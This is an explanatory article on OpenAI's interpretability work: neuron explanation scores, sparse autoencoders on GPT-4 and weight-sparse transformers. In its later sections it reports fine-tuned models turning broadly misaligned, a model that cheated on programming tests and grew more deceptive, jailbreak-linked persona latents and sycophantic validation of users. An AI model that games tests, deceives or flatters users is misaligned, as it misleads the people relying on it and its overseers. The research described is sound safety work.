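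The hypothesis is hard to refute, since a critic who finds a neuron with seemingly unrelated meanings may have missed the connection between them. Sometimes the connection can be checked. thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on strings of encoded characters in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, they were "pr" words. *Zoom In*'s cat-and-car neuron can't be checked this way, so people can still disagree about whether a V shape is one concept or a convenient label for several.

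Others had made a similar argument about GPT-2 XL. *Polysemanticity is a misnomer* compares the model's neurons to the English word "gate", which would seem to have several meanings to someone whose language has separate words for a garden gate and a vehicle gate.

### Why 1.7%, 70% and 90% are not comparable

Cammarata writes that the 2023 project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable "by our most generous measure". That measure is almost certainly the share of variance explained, because *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that 5,203 neurons had explanations that captured more than half of the variance in their activations. This is 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons.

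The explanation score is a correlation, and the square of a correlation is the share of variance that a straight-line fit accounts for. An explanation therefore captures more than half of the variance if

**score**² > 0.5, or **score** > √0.5 ≈ 0.71

This agrees with Atkinson and Feucht's figure that a score of 0.718 beats about 98.5% of the neurons. Huang and colleagues sampled from the 0.6% that meet the stricter threshold of 0.8.

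The 2026 figures answer a different question.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that passed | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |
| What was counted | Neurons | Neurons | Neuron poles |
| Sample | All 307,200 | 500 at random | Preliminary audits |
| Test | Predicted activations explain over half the variance | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

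A neuron pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that responds to one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two clean poles rather than one neuron with two meanings. In Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, about another 7% of the poles had two related functions, and Cammarata's team did not yet understand 2–4%.

The two GPT-2 XL figures at least describe the same network, so cleaner modern models cannot explain the difference between them. Chance cannot explain it either, because the margin of error for 70% of a random sample of 500 is only about four percentage points. The difference must come from some mixture of better tools and an easier test. A neuron can have one main meaning and still score well below 0.71 if its description predicts when it fires but not how strongly, or if the simulator applies the description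 badly. Separating the two effects would require running the 2023 scoring procedure on the new descriptions. Transluce came closest by scoring its improved descriptions, but it used a Llama model.

Cammarata warns against relying on a single number. His percentages depend on whether weak activations are counted. A neuron for Donald Trump, for instance, also responds weakly to MAGA hats. Counting only strong activations, he estimates from small samples that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. Tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. One tool found "unrelated jobs" for a neuron about the Titanic because it looked only at earlier words, while the neuron was often predicting that "boat" came next.

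### The technical paper and the replies

The promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Cammarata and his co-authors make a narrower claim than he did in his essay, and concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

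Tigges and colleagues first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the experts on each pass through the model. Its loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of the work depends on strong activations. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the circuits involved and found that most neurons had one such group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Finally, they had AI agents write descriptions and tested those in several ways:

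- A judge model used the description to tell text that activates the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron, for strong activations.
- Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least impressive of these figures because random text is easy to rule out. EleutherAI had already warned that random counterexamples are a weak test of whether a description is too broad. The 73% is better evidence because it measures the effect on the model, as OpenAI's ablation score did in 2023. But it applies to the strong activations, where the paper found that neurons are easiest to describe.

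*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) soon challenged the sparsity result. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share, which falls from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family. But the models grow faster than the share shrinks, so the number of neurons needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron were readable, a person would have to read up to 286,000 of them for a single token. In the model that Goodfire tested, the share kept was about 18% rather than 7.8% once inneratom-ai included a sub-network that is always on. These measurements do not test the 90% figure, which inneratom-ai has promised to study separately.

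Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He also worried that understanding some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture, according to Hindustan Times. The article gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, in combination with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Labelling each neuron correctly would not reveal the plan. testingthewaters (2026) raises the same problem in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalling that researchers wanted interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unforeseen situations. Descriptions that hold on the text studied may not hold in those situations.

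Enthusiasm was greatest among people who do not work on interpretability. thezvi quotes two OpenAI employees who thought the essay might mark a historic moment. He also quotes a post by Evžen Wybitul, who noticed that interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were calling it "fine". Wybitul was giving his impression of his own social-media feed, but Gao's lukewarm reaction is interesting because he also worked on the 2023 project.

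### Did the low scores turn researchers away from neurons?

If Cammarata is even partly right, the 2023 project may have influenced the field through a result that understated how well neurons could be explained. Researchers who believed that only one or two neurons in a hundred had a usable explanation had good reason to try sparse autoencoders instead.

There is some evidence that people used the result this way. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites the 5,203 neurons as part of its case that polysemanticity is widespread. After auditing the explanations, Huang and colleagues doubted that individual neurons were the right unit, but they recommended groups of neurons, not sparse autoencoders in particular. An IBTimes UK journalist, writing three years later, judged that the early tools "hardened the belief" in polysemantic neurons. According to Hyperdimensional's *The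 Beauty of Something Grown*, Cammarata has said he came away from interpretability "pessimistic", but that remark does not single out the scores as the reason.

Other causes of the move to sparse autoencoders are better documented. Tigges and colleagues begin their account of it with reports of polysemantic neurons and the literature on superposition, and don't list the 2023 scores as a cause. Cammarata likewise says that researchers gave up on studying networks directly because of the examples in InceptionV1. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* came out in 2022, before OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain neurons. Anthropic also had its own discouraging evidence from language models. Cammarata notes that the median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* got 0 out of 14 on a rubric for interpretability, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. It is reasonable to infer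 that the OpenAI scores added to this pressure, but no researcher seems to have named them as the reason for switching.

The scoring method had a clearer influence on later work than the scores did. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to sparse autoencoders, and EleutherAI then did the same. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* calls the OpenAI project one of the most successful approaches to automated interpretability.

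## How did OpenAI scale sparse autoencoders to GPT-4?

By the end of 2023, Bricken et al. and Cunningham et al. had trained sparse autoencoders, but only on small language models. Bricken et al.'s largest autoencoder had 131,072 latents. GPT-4 presumably represents far more concepts than those models, so capturing most of its concepts would take a much larger autoencoder, and large autoencoders were hard to train.

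In June 2024, shortly after Anthropic published similar work on one of its own models, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) described a way to train sparse autoencoders and applied it to GPT-4. They belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose leaders had already left the company. They presented a slightly revised version of their paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, at ICLR, a machine-learning conference (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025).

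### The older design and its two faults

The autoencoder reads the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer of a language model updates by adding its output. Gao and colleagues took this list from a point five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, where they expected it to contain many features but not yet be specialised for predicting the next token. They ran many of the experiments that needed less compute on GPT-2 Small.

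Call the list **x**. The design they started from, which came from Bricken and colleagues, has an encoder that turns **x** into a list of latents **z**, and a decoder that turns **z** into a reconstruction **x̂**:

**z** = ReLU(E(**x** − **b**) + **c**)

**x̂** = D**z** + **b**

Each row of the matrix E is a direction. The encoder measures how far **x** − **b** points along each one, adds a constant from **c**, and replaces any negative result with zero (the ReLU function). The decoder then adds up the columns of D, one for each latent, weighted by the numbers in **z**. These columns are the fixed directions **d** from the earlier equation for sparse autoencoders, and the numbers in **z** are the strengths f.

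Nothing in these equations makes **z** sparse. The older solution was to train the autoencoder with a penalty on active latents:

**loss** = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' sizes multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses.

The penalty shrinks even the latents that should be active. If only one latent matters and its correct value is a, giving it the value z produces a loss of (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 1, a latent that should be 3 comes out as 2.5. Gao and colleagues looked for this effect in trained autoencoders by keeping the same latents active and searching for the values that gave the best reconstruction. On average, these values were higher than the encoder's.

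The penalty is also awkward to tune, because λ does not directly set how many latents are active. A researcher has to train an autoencoder, count the active latents, change λ and train again. For their comparisons, Gao and colleagues tried five values of λ and several learning rates.

### Keeping only the largest latents

Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and used TopK, which keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero:

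**z** = TopK(E(**x** − **b**))

Suppose the encoder gives six latents the values (0.2, 3.1, 0.9, 2.4, −0.5, 1.0). With k = 2, TopK returns (0, 3.1, 0, 2.4, 0, 0), whereas ReLU would leave five latents active. The researcher now chooses the number of active latents directly, and the loss is only the reconstruction error, so no penalty pushes 3.1 and 2.4 towards zero. When Gao and colleagues repeated their search for better values on TopK autoencoders, they found no tendency for the values to be too low.

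The rule was more than ten years old. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, applied it to small images, including handwritten digits, to produce inputs for image classifiers. They liked it because it was simple, requiring only matrix multiplication and sorting. Gabriel Goh, the first author of OpenAI's article on multimodal neurons, suggested it for the GPT-4 project.

With 32,768 latents, TopK gave better reconstructions than ReLU for the same number of active latents, and the difference grew with the size of the autoencoder. TopK performed about as well as the best alternative, gated autoencoders, a recent design that avoids shrinkage by choosing which latents are active separately from estimating their strength. Its advantage over them was largely its simplicity.

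One drawback of TopK is that every token gets exactly k latents, however much or little there is to represent. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal and would have preferred to set only the average number. The autoencoder also adapts to the k used in training. When they changed k after training, in an experiment that appears only in the 2024 version, reconstruction improved for values slightly above the original k but got much worse at higher values. Training with k and 4k at once, with less weight on 4k, fixed this but slightly reduced accuracy at k.

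### Dead latents

Large autoencoders tend to waste capacity on dead latents, which stop activating during training. OpenAI's team counted a latent as dead if it had not activated for 10 million tokens. This happens with TopK because the reconstruction error adjusts only the k largest latents for each token, so a latent that is never among them does not improve.

Makhzani and Frey had noticed the problem in 2013. They started with a large k, such as 100, and lowered it to 15 over the first half of training, so that every latent could learn. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match data that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Even so, one of Anthropic's 2024 autoencoders had 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. In Gao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 Small, as many as 90% died if nothing was done to prevent it.

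They found that two measures mattered. The first is to start training with each latent's encoder direction equal to its decoder direction, so that the latent initially detects the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. Training can then change the two directions separately, whereas Cunningham and colleagues kept them equal throughout.

The other is an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents something to do. Let **e** = **x** − **x̂** be the part of the activations that the live latents fail to reconstruct. The autoencoder takes the dead latents with the largest values, typically 512 of them, and uses them to produce an estimate **ê** of this error. The full loss becomes

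**loss** = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + (1/32)‖**e** − **ê**‖²

Dead latents now receive a training signal that pushes them towards whatever the live ones are missing. This adds about 10% to the compute needed for training. In the 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4, only 7% of the latents, or a little over a million, were dead.

Dead latents do not explain why TopK did better than ReLU. The ReLU autoencoders in the comparison had equally few of them, because the team had used other methods to prevent them.

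### The scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that describes how error falls as resources grow. The error here is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always predicting the average activations. A value of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than predicting the average.

For autoencoders trained on GPT-4's activations with a fixed amount of compute, Gao and colleagues found

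L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 × C⁻⁰·⁰⁸⁴

where C is the compute as a fraction of what GPT-4's pretraining used. If C is one millionth, or 10⁻⁶, then C⁻⁰·⁰⁸⁴ is about 3.19 and the error is 0.09 + 0.179, or about 0.27. With ten times more compute, C is 10⁻⁵, C⁻⁰·⁰⁸⁴ is about 2.63 and the error is 0.09 + 0.147, or about 0.24. Each tenfold increase removes about 18% of the error above 0.09. If the formula held that far, an autoencoder trained with as much compute as GPT-4 itself would still have an error of about 0.15.

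The constant 0.09 is the irreducible error, the level the formula approaches as compute increases. It surprised the team, because a large enough autoencoder can in principle reconstruct anything perfectly. They suggested that part of the activations has little or no structure. To test the idea, they trained autoencoders on random noise, and the error fell very slowly as they added latents. The fitted exponent was −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 Small's activations, so doubling the number of latents cuts the error by less than 3% for noise and by about 16% for the real activations. Such a slow decline would be hard to distinguish from a fixed minimum, so 0.09 may not be a true limit.

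This law is an imperfect way to judge autoencoders. People train a language model for its predictions, but they train an autoencoder to get useful latents, and reconstruction is only a means to that end. Adding latents makes reconstruction easier even if the latents are no good. The law also covers autoencoders that had not finished learning.

Gao and colleagues therefore also trained autoencoders until they stopped improving. The number of tokens this took grew roughly as n⁰·⁶⁵ for GPT-4, where n is the number of latents, so ten times more latents needed about 4.5 times more text. Since each token also costs about ten times more to process, the total compute rises about 45-fold. They then fitted a law that includes both n and k:

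L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The formula gives these errors:

| | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 latents | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 1 million latents | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Limit as latents increase | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Quadrupling the number of active latents reduces the error about as much as multiplying the total number of latents by ten. The limits are also about twice the compute law's 0.09, which is another reason not to treat 0.09 as a fact about GPT-4. That number depends on how the researchers trained the autoencoders and which curve they fitted.

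At a fixed k, autoencoders for larger language models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced the error less. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep up with new models.

### Testing whether the latents are any good

Low reconstruction error does not guarantee useful latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited latents and k = 1 could assign a separate latent to every possible list of activations and reconstruct them all perfectly, without revealing anything about their structure. They therefore used four other measures, mostly on GPT-2 Small.

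One measure tests whether an autoencoder recovers features that researchers expect to exist. OpenAI's researchers assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a text is in French or whether a person it mentions is an athlete. For each task, they found the single latent that best predicted the answer and recorded how well it did. The test resembles the 2017 work on the sentiment neuron, whose lead author, Alec Radford, advised on it. TopK latents did better than ReLU latents, and both did much better than individual numbers in the residual stream. For GPT-4, the results improved during training, although the training did not use the tasks. But the measure is noisy, and it assumes that the researchers guessed correctly which features a language model would have.

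The team wanted to test whether latents have simple explanations, but its own 2023 score gives too much credit to broad descriptions, and checking for over-broad descriptions with GPT-4 would have been extremely expensive. So the team used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, a 2023 method that describes a latent by patterns of tokens rather than a sentence. The program takes a passage that activates the latent and finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half the activation. It then blanks out each remaining token in turn, and if the latent still fires, the pattern allows any token in that position.

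The patterns worked far better for some latents than others. In one example from the 2024 version, 97% of the pattern's predictions of activity were correct for a latent about pranks and puns, and it identified 56% of the cases where the latent fired. For another latent, the figures were 6% and 5%. On average, latents were easier to explain when an autoencoder had many of them and few were active at once. The team also calculated the 2023 explanation scores for 400 latents from each autoencoder, but found it hard to see any trend.

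The researchers then ran GPT-2 Small using only the patterns' predictions in place of the real latents. In the best case, it predicted text better than a bigram model, which guesses the next token from the current one alone. That is a weak result for GPT-2, and the patterns left most of what the autoencoder had captured unexplained. Some of the shortfall may come from the method, because these patterns cannot express anything very abstract.

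A third measure concerns what latents do. If a language model's computations are sparse, removing one latent should change only a few of its predictions. The team removed latents one at a time and recorded the changes in the model's scores for every possible token over a stretch of 16 tokens. If v₁, v₂ and so on are those changes, the effective number of affected scores is

(|v₁| + |v₂| + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …)

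The measure equals m if m scores change by the same amount and the others do not change. Removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the scores. Removing a single number from the residual stream affected the equivalent of 60%, which is close to what random changes would give.

The last measure is how much worse the language model predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the model's real activations. This shows whether what the autoencoder misses affects the model's predictions. TopK's lead over earlier designs was larger on this measure than on reconstruction error.

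| Measure | With more latents | With more active at once |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of expected features | Better | Better, then worse |
| Explanation by token patterns | Better | Worse |
| Sparsity of a latent's effects | Better | Better, up to a point |
| Language-model loss on substitution | Better | Better |

More latents helped on every measure, which supports scaling up. No single value of k, the number of latents active at once, was best, because fewer active latents are easier to explain but leave out more of what the model is doing. These trends broke down at k = 512, which is close to the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream. At that setting, many latents fire so often that they are no longer sparse.

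### The 16-million-latent autoencoder

For the largest run, the team trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. They split it into 512 parts to train it on many processors at once and wrote code that skips most multiplications by zero. They still did not have enough compute to train it until it stopped improving.

Some of the GPT-4 autoencoder's latents activate on the same concept in several languages or on technical ideas such as algebraic rings. OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), shows one that responds to descriptions of people or things as flawed, in passages about parenting, software and religion. The team used a smaller autoencoder for GPT-2 to test whether latents could change behaviour. They found a latent for profanity, and forcing it to negative values made the model swear much less.

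Estimates of how much of GPT-4 the autoencoder captures depend on the baseline. Earlier researchers compared the increase in loss from replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction to the increase from setting them to zero. By that measure, the 16-million-latent autoencoder preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. But setting activations to zero ruins a language model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. If zeroing raised the loss by 10 and the reconstruction raised it by 0.18, the score would be 98.2%, although an increase of 0.18 can be a large setback for an advanced model.

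Gao and colleagues preferred to measure how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the autoencoder in place. It would take 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The 98.2% figure doesn't show this loss, which matters for safety research because abilities that appear only in the most advanced models could be in the part that the autoencoder misses.

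The latents were also harder to interpret than the best examples suggest. Gao and colleagues wrote that a large fraction of the activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning, though they hoped that better methods and more scale would solve this. They also suspected that the 64-token passages they had used throughout were too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. OpenAI said that mapping all the concepts in a leading model might take billions or trillions of features. Finding features at one point in a model also does not explain how the model computes them or what it does with them afterwards.

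### Later objections

Researchers outside OpenAI soon questioned whether good scores show that an autoencoder has found anything the language model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders, mostly with k = 32, on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These copies had learned nothing from text and could not predict it.

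They then had a language model explain 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored the explanations with fuzzing, EleutherAI's test with highlighted tokens. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When they fed a model random noise in place of each token as a check, the scores fell to about the level of guessing, so the test itself was working. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and random models.

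The likely explanation is that text is sparse before any model processes it. Most words are rare, and a random network preserves much of that structure, so an autoencoder can find latents that each fire on a particular word and are therefore easy to explain. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each latent. They found that latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained models, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but not in the random models.

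So the experiment does not show that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are useful but insufficient, and recommend comparing every result with one from a random model. The gap between trained and random models was also clearer for small models, which agrees with an earlier test by Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer model. Of OpenAI's measures, explainability and reconstruction error are the most vulnerable to this objection. The loss on substitution is less vulnerable because it is meaningful only for a model that can predict text.

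Critics have also questioned how useful sparse autoencoders are. AxBench, a benchmark that Stanford researchers published in January 2025, compares methods for detecting a concept inside a language model and for steering the model towards it. Asking for the concept in the prompt was the best way to steer. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activations on text without the concept from the average on text with it. Sparse autoencoders did much worse than the leading methods on both tasks. Poor labels, rather than the latents themselves, may be part of the reason, since the benchmark chose latents by their automatically written descriptions.

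Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. It had tried using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations did better than classifiers that used the autoencoders' latents, particularly on kinds of request that were not in the training data. The team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority, though it still saw a use for them in exploring what a model represents. Its decision mattered because the team had put a lot of work into the method, including the gated design that had matched TopK.

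Both tests begin with a concept that researchers have already chosen and can illustrate with examples. A classifier trained on those examples has an obvious advantage over an autoencoder, which has to find the concept without that guidance. *Position* (2025) responds to the criticism along these lines, arguing that sparse autoencoders should be used to discover concepts nobody has thought to look for. That would preserve much of the original reason for training one on GPT-4. However, a researcher who finds an unexpected latent still has to establish what it means, and OpenAI admitted in 2024 that it had no good way to check.

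## What did OpenAI's interpretability researchers study after 2024?

In June 2025, a year after the GPT-4 autoencoder, OpenAI's interpretability researchers used a new autoencoder to investigate a safety problem that people outside the company had discovered. They later improved how they chose which latents to examine. In November 2025, an overlapping group instead trained language models whose circuits are easier to read.

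### Misaligned personas

The safety problem concerned fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result they called emergent misalignment. It is puzzling because writing insecure code and wanting to harm people seem to be quite different properties.

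In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues first tested how widely the effect occurs. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank and running a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. To measure misalignment, the team asked each model 44 questions and had GPT-4o grade an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical actions.

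Wang and colleagues also produced the effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding it for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than thousands of written examples, so they suspected that the training was bringing out something the model already represented. Some of the misaligned models wrote in their chain of thought, the text in which they work through a problem before answering, that they were playing a character, such as a "bad boy" persona. This was a hint of what the training might be bringing out.

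To look for such characters inside GPT-4o, the team trained a TopK autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active per token, on the middle layer of the model as it was before its chat training. They used it to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, an approach known as model diffing:

1. Run both versions on the 44 questions and calculate how much each latent's average activation changes.
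2. Rank the latents by how much they increased, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the models with each of these latents, by adding a multiple of its decoder direction to the activations at every token.
4. Read the text that most activates the latents that passed the steering test.

The third step is the important one, because it tests whether a latent affects behaviour. A latent passes if adding its direction makes the original model misaligned and subtracting it makes a misaligned model behave better. Steering hard enough in any direction turns a model's answers into nonsense, so the team adjusted the strength for each latent to keep incoherent answers at 10% or less. They ended up with ten latents. These are the four that steered misalignment most strongly, numbered by their rank in the second step:

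| Latent | Name | Text that activates it most |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Quotes from morally questionable characters |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Long passages of satirical bad advice |
| #31 | Sarcasm and satire | Sarcastic remarks in reported speech |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic lines from fictional characters |

The toxic persona latent also fires on jailbreaks that try to get around a model's safety training by asking it to play a character. When the team added the latent's direction to GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil villain. The latent's activation separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in the team's main comparison.

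Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to represent many kinds of character from its original training text, including unpleasant ones. A villain or a satirist is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad car advice, so a model newly trained on examples of such advice can easily fit them by strengthening one of those characters. The model then takes on the character's other behaviour too.

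The steering results are good evidence that these latents affect misalignment, but a single evil character doesn't fully explain it. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with the sarcasm latent (#31) did produce factual errors. Each set of bad examples produced a different mixture of bad behaviours, and none matched the effect of any single latent.

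The team hoped that such latents could give early warning of misalignment. In one experiment that mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad, but the toxic persona latent was already noticeably more active at 5%. It also became more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored 0% on the misalignment questions but was more deceptive on other tests.

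The team found the latent behind these warnings by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, so an unknown problem would be harder to catch. When they ranked the latents by activity on the fine-tuning examples, without using the 44 questions, the toxic persona latent and the three sarcasm latents in the table were still in the top 100. But the steering test requires researchers to know what bad behaviour to look for. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a relatively easy case, because the problem was obvious and there was only a short period of training to examine.

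The misalignment was surprisingly easy to reverse. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned a model that insecure code had made misaligned on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each (140 examples, although the researchers count 120), only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing the rate to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels, from before the insecure-code training, after 180 steps.

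Most of the ideas and methods in this project already existed. Betley and colleagues had posed the question, and the model diffing drew on work by Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic. The team labelled latents partly with OpenAI's 2023 method for explaining neurons, using the newer o3 model as the explainer. At about the same time, Soligo and colleagues found a direction that controls emergent misalignment without using an autoencoder, by subtracting a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with the autoencoder than with simpler methods. It also led them to the idea of personas, which a single direction might not have done.

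In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), who work outside OpenAI, describe persona features as a leading explanation of emergent misalignment and ask where the features come from. They repeated the comparison of latents on four openly available models and again found increases in latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception. Steering with individual latents made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents from a training corpus for text related to these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's explanation influenced what they studied, although others had discovered emergent misalignment.

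### Estimating which latents cause an answer

The first two steps of model diffing can select latents that became much more active during fine-tuning but have no effect on the bad behaviour. They can also miss a latent that does cause the behaviour if it changed only a little. The method requires two closely related models, one that behaves badly and one that does not.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried to choose latents by their estimated effect instead. The direct way to measure a latent's effect on an answer is to replace its activation with its average value and see whether the answer becomes less likely. Doing that separately for two million latents would take far too much compute, so they used attribution, which approximates each latent's effect, for all of them at once.

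Let **a** be the model's activations at one token of the prompt, **ā** their average over many prompts and **d** the latent's decoder direction. The model's loss on an answer is higher when the answer is less likely. Let **g** be the gradient of this loss, a list that gives how fast the loss changes as each number in **a** increases. The attribution is

**attribution** = −(**g** · **d**) × ((**a** − **ā**) · **d**)

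The second bracket measures how far the activations are above average in the latent's direction. The first gives how much the loss changes for each unit of movement in that direction. Their product, with the minus sign, estimates how much the loss would rise if the latent's activation returned to its average. In this example, latent A is much more active than latent B but matters less:

| | Latent A | Latent B |
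|---|---|---|
| Amount above average | 6 | 2 |
| Change in loss per unit | −0.01 | −0.25 |
| Attribution | 0.06 | 0.50 |

The method takes little compute because a single gradient calculation covers every latent. The estimate relies on the gradient staying roughly constant between the actual activation and the average one. If it doesn't, the attribution can be badly wrong.

To focus on a particular behaviour, the researchers sample a good and a bad answer to the same prompt and subtract one answer's attribution from the other's. The activations on the prompt are the same for both, so only the gradients differ. A latent that makes both answers more likely by the same amount, perhaps because it keeps the text grammatical, cancels out.

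They tried this on two misbehaving models. One had learned to give false health information and had become broadly misaligned. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't. They used 35 pairs of answers from the first model and 148 from the second. For each model, they took the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution and the 100 with the largest difference in activation, and tested both groups by steering. The attribution group contained more latents that could increase or reduce the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

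Unexpectedly, the same latent ranked first in both cases. It fires on heated political argument, and the words it promotes include "outrage" and "unacceptable". Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, the largest effects of any latent tested. Two apparently unrelated faults may therefore share a cause. But steering tests what happens when researchers force a latent on, so it is weaker evidence about what caused the original answers.

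Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe attribution as a widely used tool, and others had already combined it with sparse autoencoders to find circuits. Their contribution was to adapt it to find the source of a known fault in a single model. This made OpenAI's existing line of work more practical but didn't give outsiders a new problem to study.

### Training models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the usual type of language model, with almost all of their weights at zero. This avoided two problems with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder makes a model's activations easier to describe, but the model's weights remain as hard to interpret as before. Circuits built from the autoencoder's latents may also partly reflect the autoencoder rather than the model.

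The training rule resembles TopK, applied to weights instead of latents. After each training step, the program keeps the weights that are largest in magnitude in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The model starts dense and becomes sparser over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers also limited how many activations could be nonzero at once, usually to a quarter.

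A neuron in an ordinary model can take input from thousands of others, so the model loses little by spreading a concept across many neurons. When each neuron has only a few connections, spreading a concept out uses up connections that the model needs elsewhere. This sparsity makes the model worse at predicting text, but the researchers could offset some of the loss by adding neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. The wider model predicted text better and had simpler circuits.

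They trained these models only on Python code generated by GPT-4 and GPT-4o. To find circuits, they wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. They then pruned the model for each task by giving every node an on/off switch. A node is a single neuron or one of the channels that carry information through the model. Turning a node off freezes it at its average activation. They trained the switches to find the smallest circuit that could do the task with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

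The sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections between nodes as those in a dense model that predicted Python code about equally well. When the researchers turned off only the nodes in a circuit, the model's performance on the task fell sharply, so the circuit was necessary for the task as well as sufficient.

### How the model closes a quotation mark

A small circuit isn't necessarily easy to understand, so Gao and colleagues studied three that looked simple, spending about one researcher-day on each. The clearest one determines whether quoted text in Python code ends with a single or double quotation mark. Python accepts either, but the closing mark must match the opening one.

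The circuit relies on one attention head. In such a head, the current token produces a query and every earlier token produces a key. The better a key matches the query, the more of that earlier token's value the model copies to the current position. The circuit works like this:

1. In the model's first layer, one neuron becomes positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
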